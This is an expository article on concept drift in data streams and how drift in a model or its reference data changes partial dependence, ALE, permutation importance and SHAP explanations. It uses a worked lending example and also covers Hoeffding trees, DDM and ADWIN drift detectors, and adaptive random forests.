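# Concept drift in data streams and what it does to a deployed model's feature effects

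## Data streams, models that keep learning, and feature effects

Concept drift is a change over time in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of a model's input features and the labels it predicts. A feature effect is how a model's prediction varies with the value of one feature, and it is usually shown as a curve or a score. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues note in *iPDP* (2023) that research on explaining models has mostly dealt with models trained once on a fixed data set and then left unchanged. Once a model is in use, however, new data often keep arriving, the data may change, and the model may change with them.

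A lender might use a classifier to turn two features, an applicant's reported income and debt, into a predicted probability of default. The label is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, which is known only months or years later. The applications form a data stream, a sequence of observations that arrive in time order without a fixed end and are usually too many to store. A lender could store its applications, but a network of sensors on factory machines often can't keep its readings. Stream algorithms are typically designed for that harder case, in which they can use each observation only once.

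### Frozen, retrained and online models

The lender can run its classifier in three ways. It can deploy a frozen model, which it fits once to old loans with known outcomes and never updates. It can use a retrained model, which it replaces every quarter, for example, with a new one fitted to the most recent finished loans. Between replacements, a retrained model behaves exactly like a frozen one. Or it can run an online model, which it updates with each new labelled observation or small batch.

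Muschalik and colleagues write the online case as a sequence of models, where $f_t$ is the model at time $t$ and updating it on the newest observation gives $f_{t+1}$. For a logistic regression or a neural network, the update can be a single gradient step, a small change to the weights that lowers the error on that observation. An incremental decision tree revises its split nodes instead. They mention online credit scoring as one use, but it is a slightly awkward case because the lender often has to wait until a loan ends to learn its label, so even an online model learns from people who applied a good while ago.

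The number of functions to explain depends on how the lender updates the classifier. The lender with a frozen model has one. The lender that retrains quarterly has four a year, each dated, and could draw new plots each time it replaces the model. An online model's function may change slightly after every finished loan, so "the model" is ambiguous unless a time is specified.

### The partial dependence curve

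The partial dependence (PD) curve comes from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), a paper on boosted decision trees, but it works for any model. To get the curve for income, pick an income, give it to every applicant in a sample, leave their debts as they are, run the model on these altered applicants and average the predictions. Then do the same for the next income. In symbols:

$$PD_j(v) = E\left[f(v, X_{-j})\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

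Here $f$ is the model, $j$ is the feature, $v$ is the value it is set to for every applicant, and $X_{-j}$ is all the other features. The expectation is over the distribution of those other features, which is unknown, so the sum on the right uses $n$ observed applicants instead.

Suppose the lender's model predicts default risk, in per cent, as 5 plus 50 times debt divided by income. The sample has four invented applicants, with debt and income in thousands.

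| Applicant | Income | Debt | Risk as observed (%) | Risk at income 20 | Risk at income 25 | Risk at income 50 | Risk at income 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 25 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| D | 100 | 16 | 13 | 45 | 37 | 21 | 13 |
| Average | | 10 | 17 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The last four numbers in the bottom row are the PD curve. Predicted risk falls from 30% at an income of 20 to 10% at an income of 100.

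Those numbers depend on both the risk formula and the four debts. The debts come from the reference data, the sample an explanation method averages over when it varies or removes features. If each applicant had twice the debt and the model stayed the same, the curve would fall from 55% to 15%, a drop of 40 points instead of 20. If the debts stayed the same and the 50 in the formula were halved, the drop would be 10 points. A reader who has only the curve can't tell whether the formula or the debts changed. Some models are less sensitive to the reference data. For example, if the model simply added a term for income to a term for debt, different debts would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Friedman estimated the average from the training data, which is still common practice, but the definition doesn't require it, and the lender could use last month's applicants instead.

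In applicant D's row, an income of 20 means D would owe 80% of that income, but nobody in the sample owes more than 40%. The model still returns 45%, and the average includes it. Apley (2016) shows how large the resulting error can be in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. He generated 200 points whose two features lie close to a diagonal line, set the response to $x_1 + x_2^2$, and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. At small values of $x_1$, the PD curve was much too high because it included predictions from a region with no data, where the tree overestimated the response. He then fitted neural networks to 50 new, noisy samples, and on many of them the PD curves were so inaccurate that he judged them of little use.

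### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy is the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve, which never moves an applicant far. Cut the income range into intervals. For the applicants inside one interval, and only for them, compute how much the prediction changes as income goes from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge, and average. Add up these average changes from the left, then shift the curve vertically so that its mean over the data is zero. With edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots$, $n_k$ applicants in interval $k$, $k(v)$ for the interval that contains $v$, and $c$ for the vertical shift:

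$$ALE_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } k} \left[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\right] - c$$

With interval edges at 20, 25, 50 and 100, applicants A and B fall in the lowest interval. Raising income from 20 to 25 lowers A's risk by 2 points and B's by 5, an average of 3.5. C's risk falls by 10 points between 25 and 50, and D's by 8 between 50 and 100. The ALE curve therefore drops by 21.5 points in total, close to the PD curve's 20. But it is flatter than the PD curve at low incomes (3.5 points against 5) and steeper at high ones (8 against 5), because the people with high incomes in this sample also have high debts.

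The PD curve for income uses only the debts in the reference data, while the ALE curve also depends on which debts go with which incomes. Apley gives an extreme example, a model that multiplies two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. The PD curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero and the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$, although $\rho$ doesn't appear in the model. He doesn't favor either curve, because with an interaction that strong no single-feature curve means much on its own.

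ALE also takes little computation. It needs $2n$ model evaluations however many intervals there are, whereas a PD curve needs $n$ for each of its points, so a 50-point PD curve needs 25 times as many evaluations as ALE. The analyst chooses the number of intervals. A recent application, *BRP-GABLE* (2026), used 20, with edges at quantiles so that each interval holds about the same number of observations.

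### Permutation importance

Sometimes one number per feature is enough. Permutation importance is how much a model's error rises when someone shuffles that feature's values. The lender takes finished loans, deals the incomes out again at random among the borrowers, leaves debts and outcomes in place, and compares the error before and after. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, write it as a difference:

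$$PI_j = E\left[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\right] - E\left[L(Y, f(X))\right]$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong one prediction is, and $\tilde{X}_j$ is the shuffled feature. The idea comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici prefer a ratio in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), where 1 means the model does not rely on the feature and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss.

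Partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves don't need labels, so the lender can compute them on this morning's applications. Permutation importance needs labels, which the lender gets only when loans end, so its reference data are always somewhat old.

Shuffling also creates the same implausible applicants as the PD curve, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the scores can be highly misleading when features depend on one another. A conditional version avoids these applicants by drawing each new income from values that are plausible given the debt, but the score then measures what income adds when the debt is already known. Marginal and conditional scores often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

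A feature's importance score describes only the model it was computed for. Fisher and colleagues stress that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on quite different features, so a quarterly retraining could reorder the importances even if the borrowers had not changed.

### SHAP values

A rejected applicant will want to know about one prediction, their own. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP value for this on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. The counting starts from a baseline, usually the average prediction over the reference data. Each feature then gets a share of the difference between the baseline and the applicant's prediction. Computing the shares takes a stand-in for the prediction when only some set $S$ of the features is available:

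$$v(S) = E_R\left[f(x_S, R_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

The applicant $x$ keeps the features in $S$ and borrows the rest from $R$, a random member of the reference data. With $M$ features in total, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The weights average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Applicant B has a predicted risk of 25%, against a baseline of 17%. With B's income alone the average prediction is 25%, and with B's debt alone it is 20%. Income adds 8 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after debt, so its SHAP value is 6.5 points. Debt adds 3 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes after income, so its SHAP value is 1.5 points. The two values add up to the 8 points by which B's predicted risk exceeds the baseline.

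The contributions of the model and the reference data to a SHAP value are easiest to separate when the model is linear. If the features are also independent, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where the weight $w_j$ comes from the model and the mean $E[x_j]$ comes from the reference data.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show how much the choice of comparison data can matter when explaining a lending decision. They trained boosted trees on data from Lending Club, an American loan company, and picked a high-income applicant whose default score of 0.28 was too high to accept. When the comparison group was all applications, the baseline was 0.14, and income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When it was accepted applications only, the baseline was 0.05, and the same features had attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The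 number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both cases. An applicant who received only the first explanation would conclude, wrongly in Merrick and Taly's view, that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection. Tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes, so no default comparison group can settle which explanation to use.

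### What the model does, what the data hold, what an intervention would do

A reader of the lender's falling income curve may want to know how the model treats income, how income and default are related among borrowers, or what would happen to an applicant who got a raise. The curve can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, retell a medical example. An algorithm that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The model did give them a lower risk, and in the records they did die less often, but asthma itself did not protect them. They died less often because a standing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better care.

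Merrick and Taly consider a toy hiring model that accepts every man and nobody else, in a population where all the good lifters are men. Lundberg and Lee's original definition fills in missing features conditionally on the available ones. For a man who lifts well, it gives 0.05 credit each to being male and to lifting, although the model ignores lifting. The formula for $v(S)$ given above fills in missing features regardless of the available ones, so being male gets 0.10 and lifting gets nothing. The second answer is correct for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, because the first reflects a correlation in the population.

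To describe the relation in the data, Molnar and colleagues define a target curve, which is the PD curve of the true function $E[Y \mid X = x]$ in place of the fitted model. The model's own curve estimates this target and can miss it because the learning method is biased, the training sample was unlucky, or the reference sample is small. They propose refitting the model several times, averaging the curves and using their spread for a confidence band. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) illustrate how far off such an estimate can be while accuracy looks tolerable. They deleted 40% of the values in a data set on Portuguese red wines and filled the gaps with averages. The mean squared error rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but the estimated importance of alcohol, the top feature for predicting quality, was far too low.

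The hardest question is whether a feature effect is causal. Zhao and Hastie point out that the PD formula is identical to Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, which recovers causal effects from observational data. A PD curve can be read this way only if the model predicts well and the other features meet two conditions: they block every path through which a common cause could link the feature to the outcome, and none of them is a consequence of the feature. The lender's data probably fail both. Low income drives people into debt, so debt is partly a consequence of income. An illness can cut someone's income and also lead to a default through medical bills, but neither the income column nor the debt column records it. The 20-point drop in the curve therefore describes the model and its reference data, and is not a forecast of what a raise would do.

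### When the model or the data move on

Suppose the lender draws its income curve in January and keeps it on file. By October the typical applicant carries twice the debt, and the January curve understates how strongly predictions respond to income, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model learns online, months of finished loans have changed it too, so the curve describes a model the lender no longer uses. In both cases the lender has a stale explanation, one that is still in use but based on an earlier model or earlier reference data. Alternatively, the model and the mix of applicants may stay the same while people with a given income and debt start to default more often. The curve then still describes the model correctly but has become a poor guide to the borrowers.

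Recomputing the PD curve after every update would keep it current, but each new curve takes $n$ model evaluations per point, which Muschalik and colleagues consider infeasible on a fast stream. The lender therefore has to work out which changes make the January curve too inaccurate to keep using.

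## The kinds of concept drift and how streaming classifiers respond

The lender's stream can change because different people apply, because people with the same finances repay differently, or both. All of these cases count as concept drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, write it as a difference between two times, $t$ and $u$:

$$P_t(X,Y) \neq P_u(X,Y)$$

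Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, still use this definition, and they sort drift into kinds by splitting the joint distribution into two factors:

$$P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$$

$P(X)$ describes who applies, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance that someone with a given income and debt defaults. Real drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Virtual drift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses the term mixed drift when both change.

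In the invented figures below, the lender has 1,200 applicants a month and sorts them only by whether their debt is low or high.

| Case | Low-debt applicants | Their default rate | High-debt applicants | Their default rate | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 10% | 200 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Real drift | 1,000 | 10% | 200 | 40% | 15% |
| Real drift that cancels out | 1,000 | 8% | 200 | 35% | 12.5% |
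| Virtual drift | 600 | 10% | 600 | 25% | 17.5% |
| More defaults, same profiles | 960 | 25% | 240 | 50% | 30% |

The last column is the class frequency $P(Y)$. It rises under virtual drift even though borrowers with a given debt are no riskier than before, and it stays the same in the third row even though both groups' risks have changed. A lender that tracked only its overall default rate would miss the drift in the third row.

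The bottom row shows a purer change in class frequencies, because the proportions $P(X \mid Y)$ are the same as in January, when two thirds of the defaulters and six sevenths of the repayers had low debt. But there are now 360 defaulters instead of 150, so both the mix of applicants and the risk within each group have changed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that $P(Y)$ cannot change unless $P(X)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$ does, so a change in class frequencies always comes with real drift, virtual drift or both.

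Some authors reserve the term "prior probability shift" for cases like the bottom row, where $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. Webb and colleagues think this condition is too strict to be very useful. In their example, a factory makes equal numbers of two products, each with a 10% defect rate, and then halves the defect rate of one. That product's share of all defects falls from a half to a third, so $P(X \mid Y)$ has changed, and the definition excludes an ordinary improvement in quality.

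### Virtual drift and the learned boundary

Virtual drift counts as concept drift under the definition above, but Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) note in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that some authors call it data drift and keep "concept drift" for real drift. The word "virtual" has also had several meanings. Gama and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper, where it meant an apparent change caused by incomplete data rather than by a change in the world. Some later authors used it for a change in the data that moves the decision boundary, and others for nearly the opposite, a change that does not affect the target concept. Gama and colleagues define virtual drift as any change in $P(X)$. Webb and colleagues call that covariate drift, or "pure" covariate drift if $P(Y \mid X)$ is unchanged. Assis and colleagues, and Khan and Sadaoui, use "virtual" only for the pure case.

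Part of the disagreement is about whether a model needs updating after virtual drift. The best possible decision rule doesn't. It rejects an applicant when $P(\text{default} \mid x)$ is above some cutoff, which depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and $P(X)$ appears nowhere in it. (Real drift doesn't always move this rule either. If the cutoff is 50%, a group whose risk rises from 25% to 40% still gets loans, although a model that reports a 25% risk for them is now wrong.)

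A change in $P(X)$ can move a learned boundary even when the right decision for each input stays the same, because a model is fitted to make few errors on its data and $P(X)$ determines where most of those data lie. Suppose a lender should reject people with incomes below 50 if they owe more than 10, and people with higher incomes if they owe more than 20, in thousands, but its model can only apply one debt limit to everyone. Any limit between 10 and 20 accepts some low earners it should reject or rejects some high earners it should accept. If debts are spread evenly over that range and both mistakes count equally, the best single limit is 10 when most of the people in the range are low earners and 20 when most are high earners. So if the applicants change from mostly low earners to mostly high earners, refitting the model raises the limit from 10 to 20.

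A more flexible model can have a similar problem if it has seen too few examples. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), Cossu, Giannini and colleagues describe "zoom-in" virtual drift, where the stream concentrates on a region that used to be sparse. The old model has only a rough boundary there, and its errors now matter more. In "expansionary" virtual drift, the stream moves into a region the model has never seen. Cossu and colleagues call drift virtual as long as every input from the old region keeps its correct class. In both cases the model needs new data but doesn't need to unlearn anything. A frozen model's boundary stays where it was, and only its error rate changes.

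### The course and reach of a drift

Researchers also classify drift by how it unfolds. Gama and colleagues illustrate abrupt drift with a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with a differently calibrated one, and incremental drift with a sensor that slowly wears out. Their example of gradual drift is someone reading the news whose interest shifts from houses to holiday homes but who keeps returning to the old topic for a while. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as with Christmas borrowing.

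The line between gradual and incremental drift is the contested one. Suppose typical debt among the lender's applicants rises from 10 to 20 over a year. If the drift is incremental, most applicants in the middle of the year owe about 15. If it is gradual in Hinder and colleagues' sense, half of them owe about 10 and half about 20, perhaps because a new broker is sending in a growing share of the applications. Webb and colleagues write this second pattern as a mixture, in which the weight $f_t$ rises from 0 to 1:

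$$P_t = (1 - f_t)\,P_{\text{old}} + f_t\,P_{\text{new}}$$

They call it probabilistic drift. They use "gradual" for any drift slower than a set limit and "incremental" for one that moves steadily from the old distribution towards the new one, so a single drift can be probabilistic, gradual and incremental at once. Khan and Sadaoui report that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift, and Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, don't separate the two because the distinction makes no difference to their method.

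Sometimes the data can't show which kind of drift is happening. In the table's example of real drift, the default rate of high-debt borrowers rises from 25% to 40%. Halfway through, 32.5% of them default. Either every high-debt borrower has a 32.5% risk, or half have a 25% risk and half have a 40% risk. If the features don't distinguish the two halves and the loans are independent, the lender's records look the same in both cases.

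Recurring drift is easy to miss if the lender compares only two dates. Webb and colleagues define a drift's magnitude as the distance between its first and last distributions, and its path length as the sum of the small distances along the way. A purely seasonal stream has a magnitude of zero from one January to the next, even if its path length is large.

Drifts also differ in their reach, which Cossu and colleagues call the influence zone. A local drift, which Webb and colleagues call "subconcept drift", affects only some inputs. In their example, a new type of fraud changes $P(Y \mid X)$ only for transactions that resemble it. The real drift in the table's second row is local because the risk changed only for high-debt borrowers, while in the bottom row it changed for everybody.

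Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that a model's response to drift should depend on which parts of the feature space the drift affects. The model should learn from new examples where the inputs are new, and it can stay as it is where the relation between features and labels is stable. It has to forget old examples only where new labels contradict the old ones. They criticize most drift detectors for reporting when drift happened but not where.

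### The Hoeffding tree

An ordinary decision tree algorithm goes through all its training data to choose each split, which isn't possible with a stream. The Hoeffding tree, which Domingos and Hulten introduced in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, relies on the fact that a fairly small sample is often enough to identify the best feature to split on.

The tree starts as a single leaf. Each finished loan passes down the tree to a leaf, where the algorithm adds it to a table that counts how often each feature value occurred with each outcome. Then it discards the loan. Once enough new loans have reached a leaf, a number known as the grace period, the algorithm scores every feature by how well a split on it would separate defaulters from repayers. It splits the leaf if the best feature beats the second best by more than

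$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of loans the leaf has received, $R$ is the range of the score, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of choosing the wrong feature. The formula is the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an average of $n$ independent observations is likely to be from its true value. With two classes and information gain as the score, $R$ is 1. If the best feature leads by 0.1 and the lender accepts a risk of 0.1%, the formula requires 346 loans (Domingos and Hulten give 380). Reducing that risk to 0.0001% requires only another 345 loans.

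Two features that are almost equally good could delay a split for a very long time, so the algorithm also splits once $\varepsilon$ falls below a fixed tie threshold. In the original version, each leaf predicted its most common class. Assis and colleagues describe later versions that switch to naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats the features as independent within each class, wherever it has been more accurate.

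Domingos and Hulten assumed that the distribution doesn't change. If it does, the tree keeps learning but adjusts slowly because it keeps its old counts. Suppose a leaf for high-debt borrowers has counted 10,000 loans with a 25% default rate, and the rate then jumps to 40%. After 1,000 more loans, the leaf's estimate is only 26.4%. The splits above the leaf are permanent, even if the feature at the top of the tree is no longer useful.

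### How DDM and ADWIN decide that something has changed

To forget at the right moment, a streaming classifier usually needs a drift detector. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and others published in 2004, monitors the model's error rate. After $i$ predictions with known outcomes, it has an error rate $p_i$ with standard deviation

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

DDM stores $p_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ from when $p_i + \sigma_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i + \sigma_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2\sigma_{\min}$ and declares drift at $p_{\min} + 3\sigma_{\min}$. A stable model's error rate should hold steady or fall as it learns, so a rise this large is unlikely to be chance.

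Suppose the lender's model has made 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 10%, its lowest so far. One standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the error rate on new loans jumps to 30%, DDM warns after about 50 of them and declares drift after about 105. After 10,000 predictions at 10%, the levels are closer to 10%, but the new errors are averaged with a much longer record, so DDM needs about 310 new loans to declare drift. DDM therefore reacts more slowly after a long stable period, and it reacts only when the error rate rises.

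ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") avoids the long memory by keeping a window of recent values whose length it adjusts. Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, describe how it works. ADWIN looks for a point that divides the window $W$ into an older part $W_0$ and a newer part $W_1$ with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it drops the older part, and that cut is the alarm. "Clearly different" means a gap of more than

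$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m} \ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{2}{1/|W_0| + 1/|W_1|}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.2, the default that Gama and colleagues suggest, and a window of 1,000 predictions, two halves of 500 must differ in error rate by 10 percentage points for ADWIN to make a cut. If the newer part has only 100 predictions, the gap must be nearly 17 points. ADWIN can therefore detect a large change early, but a small one must last longer before ADWIN detects it. Bifet and Gavaldà guarantee that if the true average hasn't changed, ADWIN cuts the window at any given step with probability at most $\delta$, and that if the two parts truly differ by more than $2\varepsilon_{cut}$, it cuts with probability at least $1-\delta$. ADWIN stores the window in compressed form, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

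An alarm about errors doesn't show which kind of drift caused it. In each of the table's first four rows, the model that makes the fewest errors predicts repayment for everyone, so its error rate equals the overall default rate. Real drift raises that rate by 2.5 points and virtual drift raises it by 5, while the drift that cancels out leaves it unchanged and sets off no alarm. Hinder and colleagues point out more generally that a model's loss is loosely connected to real drift, and that the connection depends heavily on the type of model.

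Measuring errors also requires labels, which the lender waits a long time for. ADWIN can monitor any number with known limits, so the lender could run it on applicants' debts and get an alarm within days. But Gower-Winter and Krempl note that a detector without labels can only find changes in $P(X)$. It would miss a rise in defaults among people with the same finances, because their application forms would look the same as before.

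### Adaptive trees and forests

The simplest way to use a detector is to attach one to the whole model and start again after an alarm. When the drift is local, this also discards branches that were still correct. Bifet and Gavaldà's Hoeffding Adaptive Tree instead has change detectors, usually ADWIN, at every node. In outline, when a detector signals a change, the algorithm starts an alternate subtree at that node. Every later loan that reaches the node trains both the old branch and the alternate, and the alternate replaces the old branch once it is more accurate. If only high-debt borrowers have changed and the lender's tree splits first on debt, the algorithm can replace the high-debt branch and keep the other.

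Bifet and Gavaldà prove a guarantee for a variant that starts an alternate for the whole tree whenever any node starts one. After an abrupt change from one stable distribution to another, its error falls as fast as that of a new Hoeffding tree, apart from a delay of at most

$$\frac{8}{(e_2 - e_1)^2} \ln\frac{4t_0}{\delta}$$

examples, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates just before and after the change and $t_0$ is the time of the change. For a change after 10,000 examples, with $\delta$ at 0.05, the delay is about 2,700 examples if the error rose by 20 points and about 43,000 if it rose by 5. These are worst cases, but the pattern is clear enough: a drift that does little damage to accuracy can leave the old tree in place for a long time.

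The adaptive random forest (Gomes, Bifet and colleagues, 2017, *Adaptive random forests for evolving data stream classification*) combines many Hoeffding trees and makes them differ in two ways. When a labelled example arrives, each tree trains on it $k$ times, and the algorithm draws $k$ separately for each tree from a Poisson distribution with mean 6. Nearly every tree therefore uses a given example, but the example's weight differs between trees. Each new node also considers only a random subset of the features for its split.

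Every tree has its own detector with two levels of sensitivity. When the more sensitive level triggers a warning, the algorithm starts a background tree, which learns from the stream but doesn't vote. If the detector then declares drift, the background tree, already partly trained, replaces the old one. The forest predicts by a vote weighted by each tree's recent accuracy. Gomes and colleagues tried both ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test, a detector that adds up deviations from a running average, and the design works with others. Khan and Sadaoui list the forest as a "passive" method, meaning it adapts without detecting drift, but that label is hard to defend because every tree has a detector.

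Different trees can detect drift at different times, so the forest may contain trees that began learning months apart. The forest's predictions change a little as the leaves collect new counts, and can change more sharply when a new tree is added. They can also change when a tree's voting weight rises or falls, even if the tree itself stays the same.

Detectors can also determine when a tree grows. In the Local Adaptive Streaming Tree, a leaf splits when its detector signals a change, rather than at regular intervals. Assis and colleagues found that this works less well in an ensemble. Early in a stream, all the trees make nearly the same predictions, so their detectors receive nearly the same input. The trees then split at about the same time and end up too similar. Their own trees combine detector-triggered splits with the Hoeffding tree's regular checks.

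Gower-Winter and Krempl question whether streaming classifiers should have to discard their data, since storage is much cheaper than when the field began. Their Time Neutralising Tree is a batch tree that treats each stored example's arrival time as an extra feature during training. If a split on time separates the classes better than any ordinary feature, the algorithm compares older examples in that region with the most recent ones and drops the older ones whose labels follow a different pattern. It keeps examples that match the recent pattern, however old they are, so data from last winter can become useful again this winter. On 24 real and semi-real streams, the method did better than most of the alternatives they tested, without using a drift detector.

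## Theory: what each kind of drift changes in a feature effect

The lender's income curve for October can differ from January's because the model has changed, because the applicants have changed, or both. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, write a feature effect as a function of two inputs, a model and a distribution of features, and ask how far the effect can move when either one changes. With $f_s$ and $P_s$ for January's model and applicants, and $f_t$ and $P_t$ for October's, the change in a PD curve at the value $v$ is a sum of two terms:

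$$PD_t(v) - PD_s(v) = \underbrace{E_{P_t}\left[f_t(v, X_{-j}) - f_s(v, X_{-j})\right]}_{\text{model term}} + \underbrace{E_{P_t}\left[f_s(v, X_{-j})\right] - E_{P_s}\left[f_s(v, X_{-j})\right]}_{\text{data term}}$$

The equation holds for any two models and any two distributions because the average of January's model over October's applicants is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. To compute the data term, the lender runs January's model on October's applicants and subtracts January's curve from the resulting curve. The model term is the further change in the curve when the lender runs October's model on the same applicants.

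Suppose that in January the lender's model still predicts percentage risk as 5 + 50 × debt / income, and the average debt is 10. By October the average debt is 20, and a series of updates has cut the model's coefficient from 50 to 25. At an income of 20, January's curve shows a risk of 30%. January's model predicts 55% for October's applicants at that income, so the data term is +25 points. October's model predicts 30% for the same applicants, so the model term is −25 points. The two terms cancel at every other income too, so the October plot is identical to the January plot even though both the model and the applicants have changed.

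### The order of the split

The lender could also have changed the model first. October's model gives 17.5% on January's applicants, which makes the model term −12.5 and the data term +12.5. The total is the same in either order, but each term is half as large as before. The two versions of the data term differ by

$$E_{P_t}\left[f_t - f_s\right] - E_{P_s}\left[f_t - f_s\right]$$

with every function evaluated at $(v, X_{-j})$. This is zero if only the model or only the data changed. Averaging the two orders gives terms of −18.75 and +18.75, which is the Shapley rule with the model and the data as the two players, but that's a convention and no more correct than either order. In practice, what the lender has stored may settle the matter. The first order needs a saved copy of January's model, and the reverse order needs January's applicants, which a stream algorithm may have discarded.

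A small data term can also be sampling noise. At an income of 20, January's model predicts 15%, 30%, 30% and 45% for the four sample applicants, so the predictions have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If predictions vary that much among 1,200 applicants a month, the data term has a standard error of about 0.4 points even when the distribution hasn't changed.

### How large the terms can get

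Baniecki and colleagues prove an upper limit for each term. The data term is at most $2B \cdot d_{TV}$, where $B$ is a bound on the absolute value of the predictions and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one event. The limit can be halved for a model that predicts probabilities, because subtracting ½ from every prediction lowers $B$ from 1 to ½ without changing the data term. If the share of high-debt applicants rises from a sixth to a half, and nothing changes within the high-debt and low-debt groups, the distance is a third, so no point on a frozen model's income curve can move by more than 33 percentage points. The limit is loose because it has to cover every possible model.

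The model term is at most the largest difference between the two models' predictions on any input, including inputs that never occur. If an update changes predictions only for inputs that never occur, such as a person who earns 20 and owes 16, it can move the PD curve without affecting anyone's loan.

For ALE curves, the limits involve slopes instead of predictions, and they grow from left to right because the curve is a running sum. The limit on the data term assumes that the model's slope is bounded. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes decision trees, whose predictions jump at each split. Hoeffding trees and adaptive forests have the same jumps, so the limit doesn't cover them either.

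They also ran experiments on neural networks. For a network that predicts diabetes, built from a data set of 768 patients, a search algorithm could usually find changes to the reference data that drastically altered the effects, but it had much less success on a synthetic data set. These are close to worst cases, because the search selects changes that distort the effects and ordinary drift does not. Separately, they added random noise to the networks' weights, one layer after another, and in many cases the ALE curves changed far less than the PD curves. An ALE curve that barely moves is therefore weak evidence that the model has barely changed.

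### Frozen and updated models under real and virtual drift

The next table shows how far predicted risk drops, in percentage points, between an income of 20 and an income of 100. January's model matches January's true relation exactly. Under real drift, the 50 in the true relation becomes 80, and debts stay the same. Under virtual drift, the average debt doubles to 20, and the relation stays the same. The updated model has fully adapted to the drift. The last column gives the drop in the target curve, which is the PD curve of the true relation.

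| Case | Model term | Data term | Drop in the model's curve | Drop in the target curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | | | 20 | 20 |
| Frozen model, real drift | 0 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Updated model, real drift | 12 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Frozen model, virtual drift | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Updated model, virtual drift | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

With a frozen model and real drift, both terms are zero. The January curve still describes the model accurately, but it no longer matches the actual relationship between the feature and the outcome. Recomputing the curve on October's applicants would give the same result, so the lender can't fix the mismatch that way. It would have to refit the model, or at least collect new labels to find out that the model is wrong.

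An updated model's curve moves under real drift, but only as fast as the model learns. In the earlier example, the Hoeffding tree leaf still estimated a 26.4% default rate after 1,000 loans at the new rate of 40%. A new curve computed for that tree would describe the tree correctly but still be far from the current borrowers' default rates.

Real drift can also leave a fully updated model's curve unchanged. In the earlier example of real drift that cancels out, the default rate falls by 2 points for low-debt borrowers and rises by 10 for high-debt borrowers. Five sixths of the applicants have low debt, so the average change is $\frac{5}{6}(-2) + \frac{1}{6}(10) = 0$. If the changes for each debt group are the same at every income, the income curve does not change, but the debt curve does.

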